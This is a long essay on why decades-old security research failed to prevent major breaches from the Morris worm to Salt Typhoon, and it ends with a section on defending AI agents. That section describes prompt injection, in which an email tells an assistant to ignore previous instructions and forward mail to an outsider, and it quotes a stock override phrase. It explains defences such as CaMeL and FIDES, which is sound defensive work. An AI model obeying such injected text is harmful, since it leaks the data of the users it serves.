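Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program on the Internet on 2 November 1988. GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, reported that it infected up to 6,000 of the network's roughly 60,000 computers. Spafford (1988) found in *The Internet Worm Program* that the worm overflowed a buffer in one program, abused a debugging command in another, guessed passwords and exploited lists of trusted machines. It destroyed nothing, but so many copies ran at once that some computers stopped working.

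The Office of Personnel Management keeps the US government's files on its employees. In March 2014 the government's computer emergency team told the office that somebody was taking data from its network, and its staff decided to watch the intruder for a while. On 7 May a second intruder logged in with a contractor's credentials and installed a backdoor, according to a congressional report described by Krebs on Security (2016). Nobody noticed the second intruder for almost a year. According to SecurityWeek, that intruder took background investigations in July and August, personnel records in December, and fingerprints in early 2015. The personnel records covered about 4.2 million people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015). The background investigations covered 21.5 million, and many contained details of debts,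 drug use and foreign contacts.

Equifax, which keeps credit records on most American adults, received a warning in March 2017 about a serious flaw in its website software. The warning never reached the people who ran its customer dispute portal, because the company's mailing list was out of date. In May, attackers used the flaw to break in. They found a database of unencrypted usernames and passwords, used them to get into other databases, and ran 9,000 queries undetected. Fortune (2018) reports that the intrusion lasted 76 days, and that the system for inspecting network traffic had been broken for 10 months before staff noticed. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) reports at least 145.5 million victims.

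Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In 2021 a criminal group got into its network through an old remote-access account that was supposed to be out of use. The account needed only a password, which investigators later found in a batch of leaked ones. On 7 May the group used ransomware to encrypt files on Colonial's business computers and demanded payment for the key. The company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution and paid about $4.4 million.

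Change Healthcare processes a large share of American medical bills. On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to log in to one of its remote-access portals, which required no second form of authentication. Nine days later they encrypted the company's systems, and many hospitals and pharmacies could not get paid for weeks. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company, told Congress that he had decided to pay the $22 million ransom. A second group then threatened to publish the stolen data. The official count of victims eventually reached 192.7 million.

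Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for the Chinese state hackers who got into at least nine American telecommunications companies in a campaign that became public in 2024. They took records of who had called whom, listened to some politicians' calls, and reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025 the United States and a dozen allies reported that the hackers had relied on flaws that already had patches, including one from 2018. They then collected administrators' passwords from network traffic and moved into other networks through trusted connections.

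In the most recent case, according to Mandiant, criminals phoned employees in the first half of 2025 and persuaded them to give up their login details and approve a rigged version of a legitimate app. Many of the victims kept customer records with Salesforce, a cloud software company, and the app let the criminals copy those records. Extortion notes arrived much later. The extortionists claimed to have about a billion records, though they had reason to exaggerate.

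### Stolen passwords

The attackers used somebody's login details in all seven cases. The most influential early work on passwords came from Bell Labs, a telephone company's laboratory outside the military programme. *Password Security* (Morris and Thompson, 1979) described how Unix had come to store its passwords. Robert Morris was the father of the student who released the worm, and Ken Thompson wrote the self-copying compiler.

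Early systems kept users' actual passwords in a protected file. In the early 1960s, a software error at MIT swapped the password file with the daily greeting, so the computer printed the passwords on every terminal as people logged in. Backup tapes also contained the file, so anyone who had a tape could read the passwords. Unix therefore stored only a scrambled version of each password, now called a hash, which nobody knew how to unscramble.

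A thief with the file of scrambled passwords could still guess them. On the computers of the time, the first version of the scrambling took 1.25 milliseconds per word, so a thief could test a dictionary of 250,000 words in about five minutes. The thief needed to scramble each word only once to compare it with every user's entry.

Morris and Thompson made this harder by adding a salt, a random number that differs between users:

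1. When a user chooses a password, the system picks one of 4,096 possible salts and attaches it to the password.
2. It scrambles the two together, stores the salt next to the result, and throws the password away.
3. At the next login, it attaches the stored salt to whatever the user types, scrambles that, and compares.

A thief now has to go through the dictionary again for every different salt in the file, which for 100 users means about 100 times as much work. Preparing a scrambled dictionary in advance would take 4,096 versions of every word, or about a billion entries. Morris and Thompson also switched to a much slower scrambling method, which delayed each login by about half a second. At half a second per guess, the five-minute search would take about 35 hours for each salt.

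None of this helps much if the password is easy to guess. Morris and Thompson collected 3,289 user-chosen passwords and found that 86 percent were either very short or in a dictionary or list of names. Fifteen were a single character. At one site, the computer instead generated passwords of eight random letters and digits, and trying every combination would have taken 112 years. But the random number generator had so few possible starting points that a friendly user found every password with about a minute of computing.

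Users were slow to choose better passwords. Klein (1991), in *Hacking*, reported cracking 24.2 percent of 13,797 accounts by trying words. The 1988 worm carried a list of 432 likely passwords and also tried each user's name forwards and backwards. It could test its guesses privately because anyone on a Unix machine could read the file of scrambled passwords. Morris and Thompson had said that hiding even the scrambled passwords was worth some effort. Some versions of Unix already hid them, and Spafford recommended that the rest do the same.

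Salting required few resources and was public and in use by 1979, but some large companies still hadn't adopted it thirty years later. In 2012 thieves published 6.5 million scrambled passwords from the networking site LinkedIn, which had not salted them.

Salting also doesn't stop an attacker who already has the password, as at the personnel office, Colonial and Change Healthcare. The usual remedy is to require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a device. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that 99 percent of the personnel office's users needed only a password. Krebs on Security quotes congressional investigators as concluding that requiring a second proof for remote logins in early 2015 would have ended the intruder's access. But the background files had been taken months earlier, so to protect them the office would have had to act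 in spring 2014, when it learned of the first intruder.

The idea was old by then. In 1981 Leslie Lamport of SRI showed how to log in with a different password every time. Let *f* be a scrambling function that nobody can reverse, and let *x* be the user's secret. The user applies *f* to *x* 1,000 times and gives the system the result. To log in the first time, the user sends the result of applying *f* 999 times. The system applies *f* once more, checks that it gets the stored value, and stores what the user sent. The next login uses 998 applications. Someone who overhears one password can't work out the next, because that would require reversing *f*. By the late 1980s companies could also buy pocket devices that displayed a new code every minute.

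### Machines that trusted each other

Three years before his worm, the younger Morris warned about a weakness in Unix networks while at Bell Labs. *A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software* (Morris, 1985) explained that each machine kept a list of trusted machines, whose users could run commands on it without a password. It recognised these machines by the sender's address on each message, but the sender filled in that address and could fake it.

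The attacker still had one obstacle. When machine B receives a request for a connection, it replies with a number that the other side must send back. If the attacker, on machine A, pretends to be C, the reply goes to C. Morris got around this as follows:

1. A floods C with requests until C starts ignoring new messages.
2. A opens an honest connection to B and notes the number that B sends. B's software adds 64 for each new connection, so A can predict the next number.
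3. A asks B for another connection, giving C's address. B sends its number to C, which ignores it.
4. A sends B the predicted number. B concludes that it is talking to C and runs whatever command A sends next.

Morris wrote that this worked "fairly reliably". He suggested making the numbers random, though he thought that would only make the attack somewhat harder. He preferred that machines trust only others on the same physical network, and that the gateways between networks block outside messages with forged internal addresses.

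His worm exploited the same lists of trusted machines but did not need to forge an address. Once it had broken into one machine, it could connect from that machine's real address, and other machines that trusted the address let it in. Address forgery became famous after an intruder used it on Christmas Day 1994 against Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher. Shimomura's pursuit of the culprit led to the arrest of the hacker Kevin Mitnick.

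A better defence had been available in principle since 1976, before Morris wrote, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key by some safe route, such as a courier. Diffie and Hellman showed how to agree on a secret key over a channel that others could read.

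Suppose Alice and Bob openly choose the numbers 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23, and sends Bob the remainder, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same, and sends 19. Alice then raises 19 to her secret power and Bob raises 8 to his:

19⁶ mod 23 = 2 and 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2,

where "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. They now share the number 2, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19, and would need to find one of the secret powers. That is easy here, but no ordinary computer can do it when the numbers are hundreds of digits long and well chosen.

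Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which only one person can make but anyone can check. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical way to make them. Signatures solve the problem of the forged address. Machine B sends a fresh random number to whoever claims to be C. Only C has the private key needed to sign it, and B checks the signature with C's public key.

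Morris did not suggest this in 1985. The calculations were slow on the computers of the day, and a patent covered the MIT method in the United States until 2000. SSH eventually replaced trusted lists on Unix. Tatu Ylönen, a Finnish researcher, wrote it in 1995 after someone collected passwords from his university's network. SSH encrypts the connection and has each machine prove its identity with a key.

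The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, supported Diffie and Hellman's paper. The military's contribution was mixed. The Navy helped pay for the MIT work, but in 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the engineering society that had published Diffie and Hellman's paper, warning that such publications might break export law. British government cryptographers had discovered the main ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997.

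Morris's advice to trust only machines on the same physical network has held up less well than his attack. Most organisations adopted something like it, guarding the network's border and largely trusting the machines inside. At the personnel office and Equifax, the attackers met few obstacles once they got past the border. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) recommended that federal agencies move towards "zero trust", in which a machine inside the network has to prove its identity like any other.

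### More access than the job needed

Network trust explains how attackers moved between machines, but they also benefited from accounts that could open far too much. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT, who had both worked on Multics, published eight principles for designing protection:

- Keep the mechanism small and simple.
- Refuse access unless somebody has specifically allowed it.
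- Check every access.
- Don't rely on keeping the design secret.
- Where possible, require two keys rather than one.
- Give every program and user "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".
- Share as little machinery between users as possible.
- Make protection easy enough that people use it correctly without thinking.

Several of these overlap with the requirements for a reference monitor, which is unsurprising, since the military helped fund Multics and the research on it. The sixth, least privilege, is the most directly relevant to later breaches. It limits what an attacker gains from a stolen password or a flaw, even if every other defence fails.

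Equifax is the clearest example of one compromised system giving attackers access to many others. A congressional investigation found that the company's dispute portal needed three databases, but attackers used it to reach 48 others. In the Salt Typhoon campaign, one administrator's account gave the hackers access to more than 100,000 routers, according to a White House official. Spafford had noticed the same problem on a smaller scale in 1988. Many Unix services ran under one shared account, so an attacker who took over one service might take over the others. He suggested giving each service its own account, which he estimated would add about a dozen accounts to a system.

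Attackers often gain more access without exploiting a software vulnerability. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* quotes Verizon's finding that this was true of 83 percent of cases in which attackers gained extra privileges. CIS has an interest in this figure because it publishes guides to configuring computers safely, but the figure fits the breaches in this section.

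Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper is still standard reading, so the industry has probably heard of least privilege. But applying it requires somebody to work out what access each job needs and keep the answer up to date. Employees complain at once if they have too little access, while too much causes no visible harm until there is a break-in. The paper gave designers a goal but gave administrators no easy way to achieve it. Its last principle, about ease of use, concerns the same difficulty.

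### Noticing the intruder

Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned two further ideas that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. One was to keep reliable records of break-ins, but they doubted this would work because an intruder who controlled the system could alter the records.

James Anderson was more hopeful. In 1980, eight years after editing the panel's report, he wrote another on audit logs for a government client. Security officers received the logs as huge printouts they could hardly use. Anderson proposed having a computer search them for unusual behaviour, such as a user logging in at a strange hour or reading far more files than normal.

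He sorted the people to look for into three kinds. A masquerader uses somebody else's account, a misfeasor abuses their own, and a clandestine user has enough control of the machine to stay out of the logs. Masqueraders were the most promising to look for, since they would probably behave differently from the account's owner. The intruders at the personnel office, Colonial and Change Healthcare were all masqueraders.

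Dorothy Denning of SRI turned this into a general model, published in 1987. Her system would build a statistical profile of each user and raise an alarm when the user's activity departed from it. One version would calculate the mean of past values and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. It would treat a new value as abnormal if it was more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. If a clerk opens 20 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and *d* is 4, the alarm goes off when the clerk opens more than 60 files in a day.

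Denning noted that the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/*d*², whatever pattern the values follow. With *d* = 4, that is 1/16, or 6.25 percent. An organisation that checks 10,000 employees once a day would get 625 false alarms daily in the worst case, and fewer than one if the values followed a bell curve. Real behaviour is somewhere in between, and even 50 false alarms a day would make it easy to overlook a real one.

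People had already shown that they could catch an intruder by checking computer records. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, looked into a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts for computer time. He traced it to a hacker in West Germany who was selling what he found to the KGB. Morris and Thompson had also advised recording every login attempt.

This research received government money, and the Navy helped pay for Denning's work. It shared some people with the effort to build secure kernels but was separate from it. Unlike that effort, it assumed that some attackers would get in.

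Detection is now a large industry, with uneven results. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) says that organisations discovered the intrusion themselves in 52 percent of its cases, outsiders told them in 34 percent, and the attackers told them in 14 percent. Half of all intruders had been inside for 14 days or less when the organisation learned of them, partly because extortionists announce themselves. In espionage cases the median was 122 days.

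Organisations often can't reconstruct what happened even after they discover a breach. Intrusions involving one stealthy backdoor lasted an average of 393 days, while many companies keep their logs for only 90 days. Mandiant also describes intruders who clear the logs, as Saltzer and Schroeder had feared, and it advises sending copies to a separate system immediately. Equifax didn't notice that the system it had bought to inspect its traffic had stopped working.

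### Tricked staff, late patches and ransoms

Very little early work addressed three other common causes. Researchers thought much more about disloyal operators and bribed engineers than about honest employees fooled over the phone. Karger and Schell's scenario of rigged updates sent with forged stationery probably came closest.

Public-key cryptography has since helped against one kind of deception, the fake website. A passkey, which replaces a password, signs a message that includes the address of the website asking for it, so a signature made on a fake site doesn't work on the real one. Passkeys would not have stopped the callers of 2025 once an employee had logged in to the real service and approved the criminals' app. Applying least privilege by limiting which apps employees may approve would have helped. Mandiant also describes callers who impersonate employees and ask the help desk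 to reset their passwords and second proofs of identity. Verizon found that in simulated attacks, people fell for phone calls and text messages 40 percent more often than for emails.

The early researchers wrote even less about how to get patches installed. The Anderson panel had dismissed patching, so it had little reason to study how thousands of organisations would keep up with patches. The problem was already visible in 1989, when GAO described a break-in at a site that had not installed the manufacturer's fix for the hole the intruder used. Equifax had about nine weeks to patch between the warning and the first theft, and some of Salt Typhoon's victims had years.

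Patching has recently slowed. Organisations in Verizon's sample fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that the US government lists as under attack, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the sample as 13,000 organisations and says that Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. The typical organisation had 50 percent more of the listed flaws to deal with than the year before.

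Ransomware, which appeared in 48 percent of the breaches Verizon studied, was the biggest gap in the early research. The Bell–LaPadula model left out availability, which few early researchers studied. Virgil Gligor of the University of Maryland published a paper in 1983 on how one user could deny others a shared service, but it was not about extortion.

In 1989 somebody mailed thousands of floppy disks that claimed to contain information about AIDS. The program on them eventually scrambled the names of the user's files and demanded $189. Experts soon wrote a program to undo the damage, because the disk contained everything needed to unscramble the names. In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung of Columbia University pointed out that public-key cryptography would remove this weakness. The malicious program would carry only the attacker's public key and use it to encrypt the key that had locked the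 files. Even a complete analysis of the program would not let victims recover their files, because only the attacker would have the private key. Modern ransomware generally works this way, and Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, gave criminals a convenient way to collect ransoms.

Computer centres had long kept backups in case of fire or disk failure, and a good backup also reduces a ransomware victim's need to buy the decryption key. That may be one reason 69 percent of the ransomware victims in Verizon's sample did not pay. But attackers with an administrator's account can often delete the backups, and Mandiant says they now do this systematically. Mandiant recommends keeping copies offline or in a form nobody can alter, and protecting them with accounts separate from the company's everyday ones.

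## Was the failure one of foresight or of adoption?

The failure was partly one of foresight and partly one of adoption. By the mid-1970s researchers had described most of the kinds of flaw that attackers later used, and industry ignored cheap defences against several of them. But the researchers' main remedy, a highly rated system built around a security kernel, would have prevented only part of the harm in the large breaches, and few customers had a reason to buy one. People who worked on these systems still disagree about whether foresight or adoption was the larger failure.

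### Three explanations

In 2002 Karger and Schell reviewed their attack on Multics and found "few, if any, fundamentally new vulnerabilities" since. Meanwhile, organisations were using systems weaker than Multics in environments more exposed than any the Air Force had considered safe for Multics. Karger and Schell saw only four possible explanations: the new systems were better than they looked, attackers were less capable or motivated, the information was worth less, or people failed to recognise that they needed better technology. They clearly believed the last. Bell took a similar view in a 2005 retrospective on his model.

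Karger and Schell also thought it "unthinkable" that another thirty years would pass without either horrific disasters or effective security in ordinary products. Twenty-four years later, neither has quite happened. Breaches have been expensive, but people rely on computers more than ever. Phones have mandatory access controls, but most offices run on software that needs patching every month.

Lipner puts more of the blame on the research. His list of "blind alleys" includes mandatory controls, formal models, excessive documentation, and features that customers never used. He credits the Orange Book with making manufacturers more aware of security, but thinks it did more harm than good. He also says that the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on an NSA project, makes the same point about the market and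 adds that even the national security agencies could not resist the features and low cost of commercial technology, despite repeated warnings about its security.

The third explanation is economic. As Ross Anderson put it in *The Threat*, when "Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure, things break". His earlier *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) compared cash-machine fraud in several countries. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

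He gave two more reasons why software companies neglect security. The first company to win a market tends to keep it, because programmers write for the system with the most users, and users choose the system with the most programs. A company in that race risks losing if it is late or annoys programmers with strict access rules. Buyers also can't tell secure products from insecure ones. He compared this to a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $2,000, so owners of good cars won't sell. Soon only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000.

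### How large was the danger?

Butler Lampson, who described the confinement problem in 1973, gave a different economic explanation. His *Computer Security in the Real World*, from the early 2000s, says that people don't buy strong security "because the danger is small, and because security is a pain". Most houses are easy to break into, and their main protection is the chance that the police will catch the burglar. Lampson thought that computer users were making a similar judgement from experience.

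A company could refuse a security measure for either Ross Anderson's reason or Lampson's. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance each year of a breach that would cost everyone affected a total of $100 million. A measure that halves the risk is worth $1 million a year and costs $500,000. In Anderson's explanation, the company refuses the measure because it would bear only part of the loss. If its share is a quarter, the measure is worth only $250,000 to the company, even though people in general would gain from it. In Lampson's explanation, the risk is too small to justify the measure. If the chance of a breach is really 0.2 percent, the measure is worth only $100,000 to everyone together, and the company is right to refuse it.

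None of these writers thinks the main ideas were unknown. Ross Anderson writes that people understood by the early 1970s that the critical part of a system should be small enough for them to find its bugs, and Lampson lists the rule against writing information down to a lower security level among the field's intellectual successes. They disagree about whether buyers were wrong to do without systems built on these ideas. Karger and Schell think buyers misjudged the danger. Lampson thinks they judged it about right, Ross Anderson thinks they left other people to bear the losses, and Lipner thinks they were turning down a bad product.

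Some of the breaches since then support Ross Anderson's argument. American officials blame China for three of the seven described earlier: the personnel office, Equifax and Salt Typhoon. Much of the harm in those cases fell on US counterintelligence and on the people whose data was taken. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, or about $4 per victim.

Change Healthcare fits his explanation less well. Its parent company put its own costs from the attack at about $3.1 billion in 2024. Company policy already required a second proof of identity on internet-facing systems, but someone had failed to apply it to one portal. The military is also a problem for his explanation, because it bought ordinary products even though it would have suffered from the loss of its own secrets. However, the officials who chose the products were seldom the ones who would have suffered.

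Lampson's claim that the danger was small was reasonable when he made it, but it is much weaker now. He expected buyers to change their priorities once flaws caused serious damage. Ransomware has tested this, because the company that guards the data pays directly when it is attacked. Around 2021, insurers began refusing to cover companies that allowed remote login with only a password.

### Would a highly rated system have stopped the breaches?

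Suppose every computer in the seven cases had an A1 rating and its owner had labelled the data sensibly. According to Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, a system rated B2 or above can resist large classes of attacks on the operating system itself, but even A1 does nothing to control how information moves between users and files at the same security level.

| Case | Stopped? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
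| Morris worm | Partly | Even C1 required systems to protect their password data, but the worm could spread as an ordinary program |
| Personnel office | Partly | Labels could have kept one login from reaching every kind of file, unless the job required them all |
| Equifax | Partly | The flaw in the website would have remained, but labels could have protected the 48 databases it didn't need |
| Colonial Pipeline | No | The stolen password would still have worked, and secrecy rules don't stop someone from encrypting files at their own level |
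| Change Healthcare | No | The same, and most of the medical bills would probably have had the same label |
| Salt Typhoon | Partly | Stricter development would probably have removed some router flaws, but administrators' passwords would still have worked |
| Salesforce customers | Partly | Employees couldn't have approved an outside app on their own, but the callers also had login details |

For the personnel office, Equifax and the Salesforce customers, most of the benefit comes from the labels, which even a system rated only B1 had. High assurance would matter if the attackers tried to get around the labels by breaking the operating system, as a foreign intelligence service might. Salt Typhoon is the strongest case for high assurance. A router does one fixed job, so its maker can leave out a lot of code, and a router without flaws doesn't depend on its owner to install patches.

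SolarWinds isn't one of the seven cases, but it might have been another good one. Karger and Schell say that A1 required the manufacturer to build each new version from source code with a strictly controlled compiler, and they trace this rule to their own warning about compilers.

These verdicts are generous to the Orange Book because they depend on owners choosing good labels and keeping them up to date, when many owners had not even installed patches. They also depend on the whole system being as strong as its rated parts. In the mid-2000s, Weissman and Levin surveyed about a dozen security products that met the government's evaluation requirement and found that every one needed additional untrusted code to work where customers wanted to use it.

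### Was there ever an affordable version?

The trusted core of LOCK, Honeywell's attempt at an A1 system, took 211,000 hours of work, according to Smith (2013) in *TCSEC*. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost about $21 million. This comes to $700,000 per customer if spread over 30 customers, roughly the number that bought the original SCOMP, or about $2 if spread over ten million.

A secure system could therefore have been cheap only if nearly everyone bought it. Karger and Schell say that manufacturers blamed customers for being unwilling to pay, while customers said that nobody had offered them a mainstream product with strong security. Both could be true. A company that built such a product would have had to spend the money up front and release it late, with fewer features than its competitors' products.

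Honeywell got mandatory access controls adopted by including them in the standard Multics product, so people who wrote programs for Multics had to make them work under those controls. Other manufacturers sold such controls as an option, and many programmers didn't know they existed. Android later made mandatory controls standard too, on a much larger scale.

Later versions cost money too. Smith, who worked on the mail guard built on LOCK, says it was hard to move to newer hardware and the NSA didn't want to pay for the work again. In his view, the agency chose SELinux instead and "flushed formal assurance down the toilet". Karger and Schell had doubts about SELinux. Its example policy alone took up an estimated 1,767 kilobytes, over two and a half times the size of the 1973 Multics core, which people then considered very large.

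But SELinux was free, worked with existing programs, and is now on billions of phones. So an affordable version of the mandatory controls existed by 2000, though without the proofs. There was no affordable kernel with proofs until seL4 in 2009.

### Did high ratings protect anyone?

Lipner's point that evaluated products fared no better under attack is good evidence that a C2 rating didn't make a product hard to attack. It would be damaging if it also applied to the highest classes, but it is almost no evidence about A1, because 61 of the 76 ratings in his table were below B2 and the people hunting for flaws in the late 1990s were mostly looking at popular commercial software. He cites one conference talk from 2008 and gives no figures.

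Ratings can even mislead. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes the claim that some evaluation schemes are so badly run that "approved" products are less secure than random ones. In 2006 the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, apparently because dubious companies had more reason to want one. The seal scheme was much laxer than the Orange Book, so this finding isn't much evidence about A1 either.

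The evidence in favour of high ratings is also thin. At a 2013 conference, Schell said that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch, and gave Blacker and the evaluated version of Multics as examples. Smith replied that he had used Multics systems whose operators fixed and improved them over time. Schell and some NSA veterans then described a Multics at the agency that had run for 20 years without patches. Nobody showed that it had stayed secure, and few attackers could have reached it. The failed attacks on the seL4 quadcopter are better evidence, because those attackers had the source code.

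### Claims that nobody can refute

Karger and Schell called it "essential" to rebuild systems around a kernel. In 2016 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that such claims can't be tested. To refute the claim that a system is not secure without some measure X, someone would have to produce a secure system without X. But no observation can show that a system is secure, since an attacker may succeed later. A break-in can show that a measure was not enough, but nothing can show that it was unnecessary. Herley thought this was why lists of security advice keep growing.

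One reply is that the problem lies in the word "secure". If security means a precise property, such as noninterference, people can sometimes prove that a system has it. Such proofs are feasible for a kernel but not for a hospital's whole network. In 2017, Jonathan Spring, Tyler Moore and David Pym made a broader reply to complaints that security research is unscientific. They argued that scientists explain how things work and compare cases as well as refuting universal claims, and that security researchers can do the same.

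Research has sometimes removed bad advice. Many organisations used to make people change their passwords every few months. In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina showed that, for about 41 percent of accounts, someone with an old password and a scrambled copy of the new one could work out the new password within seconds. The US standards agency dropped the rule in 2017. The researchers had shown only that the rule did much less good than people thought, not that anyone was secure without it.

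Herley is right that the word "essential" makes Karger and Schell's claim about kernels impossible to check. Others could have checked a claim that a kernel makes break-ins rarer or harder. Schell's claim that A1 systems never need security patches can at least be tested, since a single necessary patch would refute it.

### Did secrecy delay the defences?

Secrecy can't explain why industry ignored the security kernel, because the Anderson panel's report, which proposed it, was unclassified. The Defense Department did classify the Ware report, partly because government officials had worked on it and readers might take it for official policy, according to a preface that Schaefer quotes.

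Karger and Schell complained in 1974 that the managers of penetrated computers restricted reports of the break-ins, often without good reason. They thought this did nothing to deter a skilled attacker and could delay a proper solution. However, they held back their own report until Honeywell had repaired the holes it described.

Adam Shostack makes the same argument about buffer overflows. He believes that if the 1996 tutorial had come out in 1985, most of the defences would have been ready before the Internet reached the public. A commenter on Shostack + Friends objected that such attacks cost far more after the tutorial than before, and that experts had already written about overflows after the Morris worm. The second objection is harder to answer, because publishing a description was not enough to make companies act. Anyone in the field could read from 1988 how the worm had used an overflow,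 but compilers that detected such attacks appeared only about ten years later, when attacks had become common.

In other cases secrecy probably did cause delay. According to the same discussion, Steven Bellovin, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to break into computers through the system that translates Internet names into addresses. He withheld his paper for fear of helping attackers, but they learned of the method anyway.

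### From shared computers to personal ones

The move to personal computers, more than secrecy, made the kernel seem irrelevant. A kernel keeps the users of one machine apart, but a PC usually had only one user. Its owner also had to administer it without training.

Networks then exposed computers to strangers again. Lampson recalls that a computer once had a few dozen users from one organisation and ran programs from a few suppliers. By the time he was writing, anyone on the Internet could attack a computer, and web pages ran strangers' code on it without the owner knowing. Even an A1 system would have given little help, because that code ran with the owner's permissions and at the same security level as everything the owner wanted to protect.

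The failure was partly one of foresight. The Anderson panel had predicted cheap computers joined by networks, and it knew that a malicious program could misuse its user's access. But its successors' rules divided data by secrecy and people by clearance, which was little use on a computer where the photographs, bank details and downloaded games all belonged to one person. Phone makers eventually divided data and access by program instead. Android gives each app its own user account, a Unix feature originally designed to separate people.

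## Do the old ideas help to secure AI agents?

The old ideas help against one important kind of attack. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that can also use tools to read email, send messages or pay bills. Since 2025, designers have used ideas from the 1970s to build checks between the model and its tools. In tests, these checks stop nearly every such attack, but they also stop agents from finishing many ordinary tasks.

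### A hostile email

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes an employee who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. In one of the emails, an attacker tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The assistant receives the employee's request and the attacker's email as one stream of text, and it may act on either. This is prompt injection, in which an AI system follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction.

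*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes a real flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, which could make Microsoft's office assistant Copilot leak data without the user doing anything. Known harm is still modest. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, kept prompt injection at the top of its list for language models in August 2026 despite few incidents.

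Like a Trojan horse, the attack makes a program misuse its access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. But the attacker didn't write the assistant, and the assistant isn't malicious. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an earlier program that wasn't malicious but was misused in the same way. In about 1977 Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler with permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

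The compiler was using two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, with "no way to keep them apart". Hardy's remedy was capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that PSOS was also designed around. The user would give the compiler a token that identified the output file and granted permission to write to it. A user without a token for the billing file could not get the compiler to write to that file.

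A language model is even easier to confuse. Tymshare's compiler could distinguish file names from the rest of its input, but a model may treat any sentence it reads as a command. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman et al., 2025) compares this to memory corruption, in which a computer runs an attacker's data as code. It reports that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024.

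### One request, step by step

Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025, are designed on the assumption that attackers will sometimes fool the model, so they check its actions from outside, as a reference monitor would. Both build on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to keep untrusted text away from the model that plans and uses tools, and to have a second model without tools read that text instead.

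FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary. Costa and colleagues took this way of combining labels from a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning.

FIDES can handle the employee's request like this:

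1. The planning model, which has seen only the request, calls the tool that reads email.
2. FIDES labels the emails untrusted, stores their text, and gives the planning model only a name for the stored text.
3. The planning model has the reading model summarise the stored text. The attacker's sentence may fool the reading model, but that model can't send anything. FIDES stores the summary and labels it untrusted as well.
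4. The planning model calls the tool that sends messages, with the manager as the recipient and the stored summary as the content.
5. FIDES checks the call against its policy. The decision to send a message and the choice of recipient came from the employee, so FIDES allows the call even though the content is untrusted.

The attacker could still spoil the summary, for instance by making it blank, but could not change where it goes. FIDES can also enforce secrecy, but then the manager would need permission to read the original emails, which could block this normal request.

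In CaMeL, the planning model writes a complete program for the task before any model reads an email. CaMeL then runs the program, tracks the source of each piece of data, and checks every use of a tool against a policy. An email can affect which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add new ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which can't stop an agent from emailing secrets if the sandbox allows email. Phone sandboxes have the same weakness.

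Sometimes an agent's plan has to depend on what an email says, such as when the user asks it to add any requested meeting to the calendar. FIDES can restrict the model that reads the email to answering yes or no, and then show that answer to the model that makes the plan. An attacker can change the answer but can't fit an instruction into one bit. Designers of secure systems used the same reasoning when they limited the speed of covert channels they couldn't close.

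### Tasks lost

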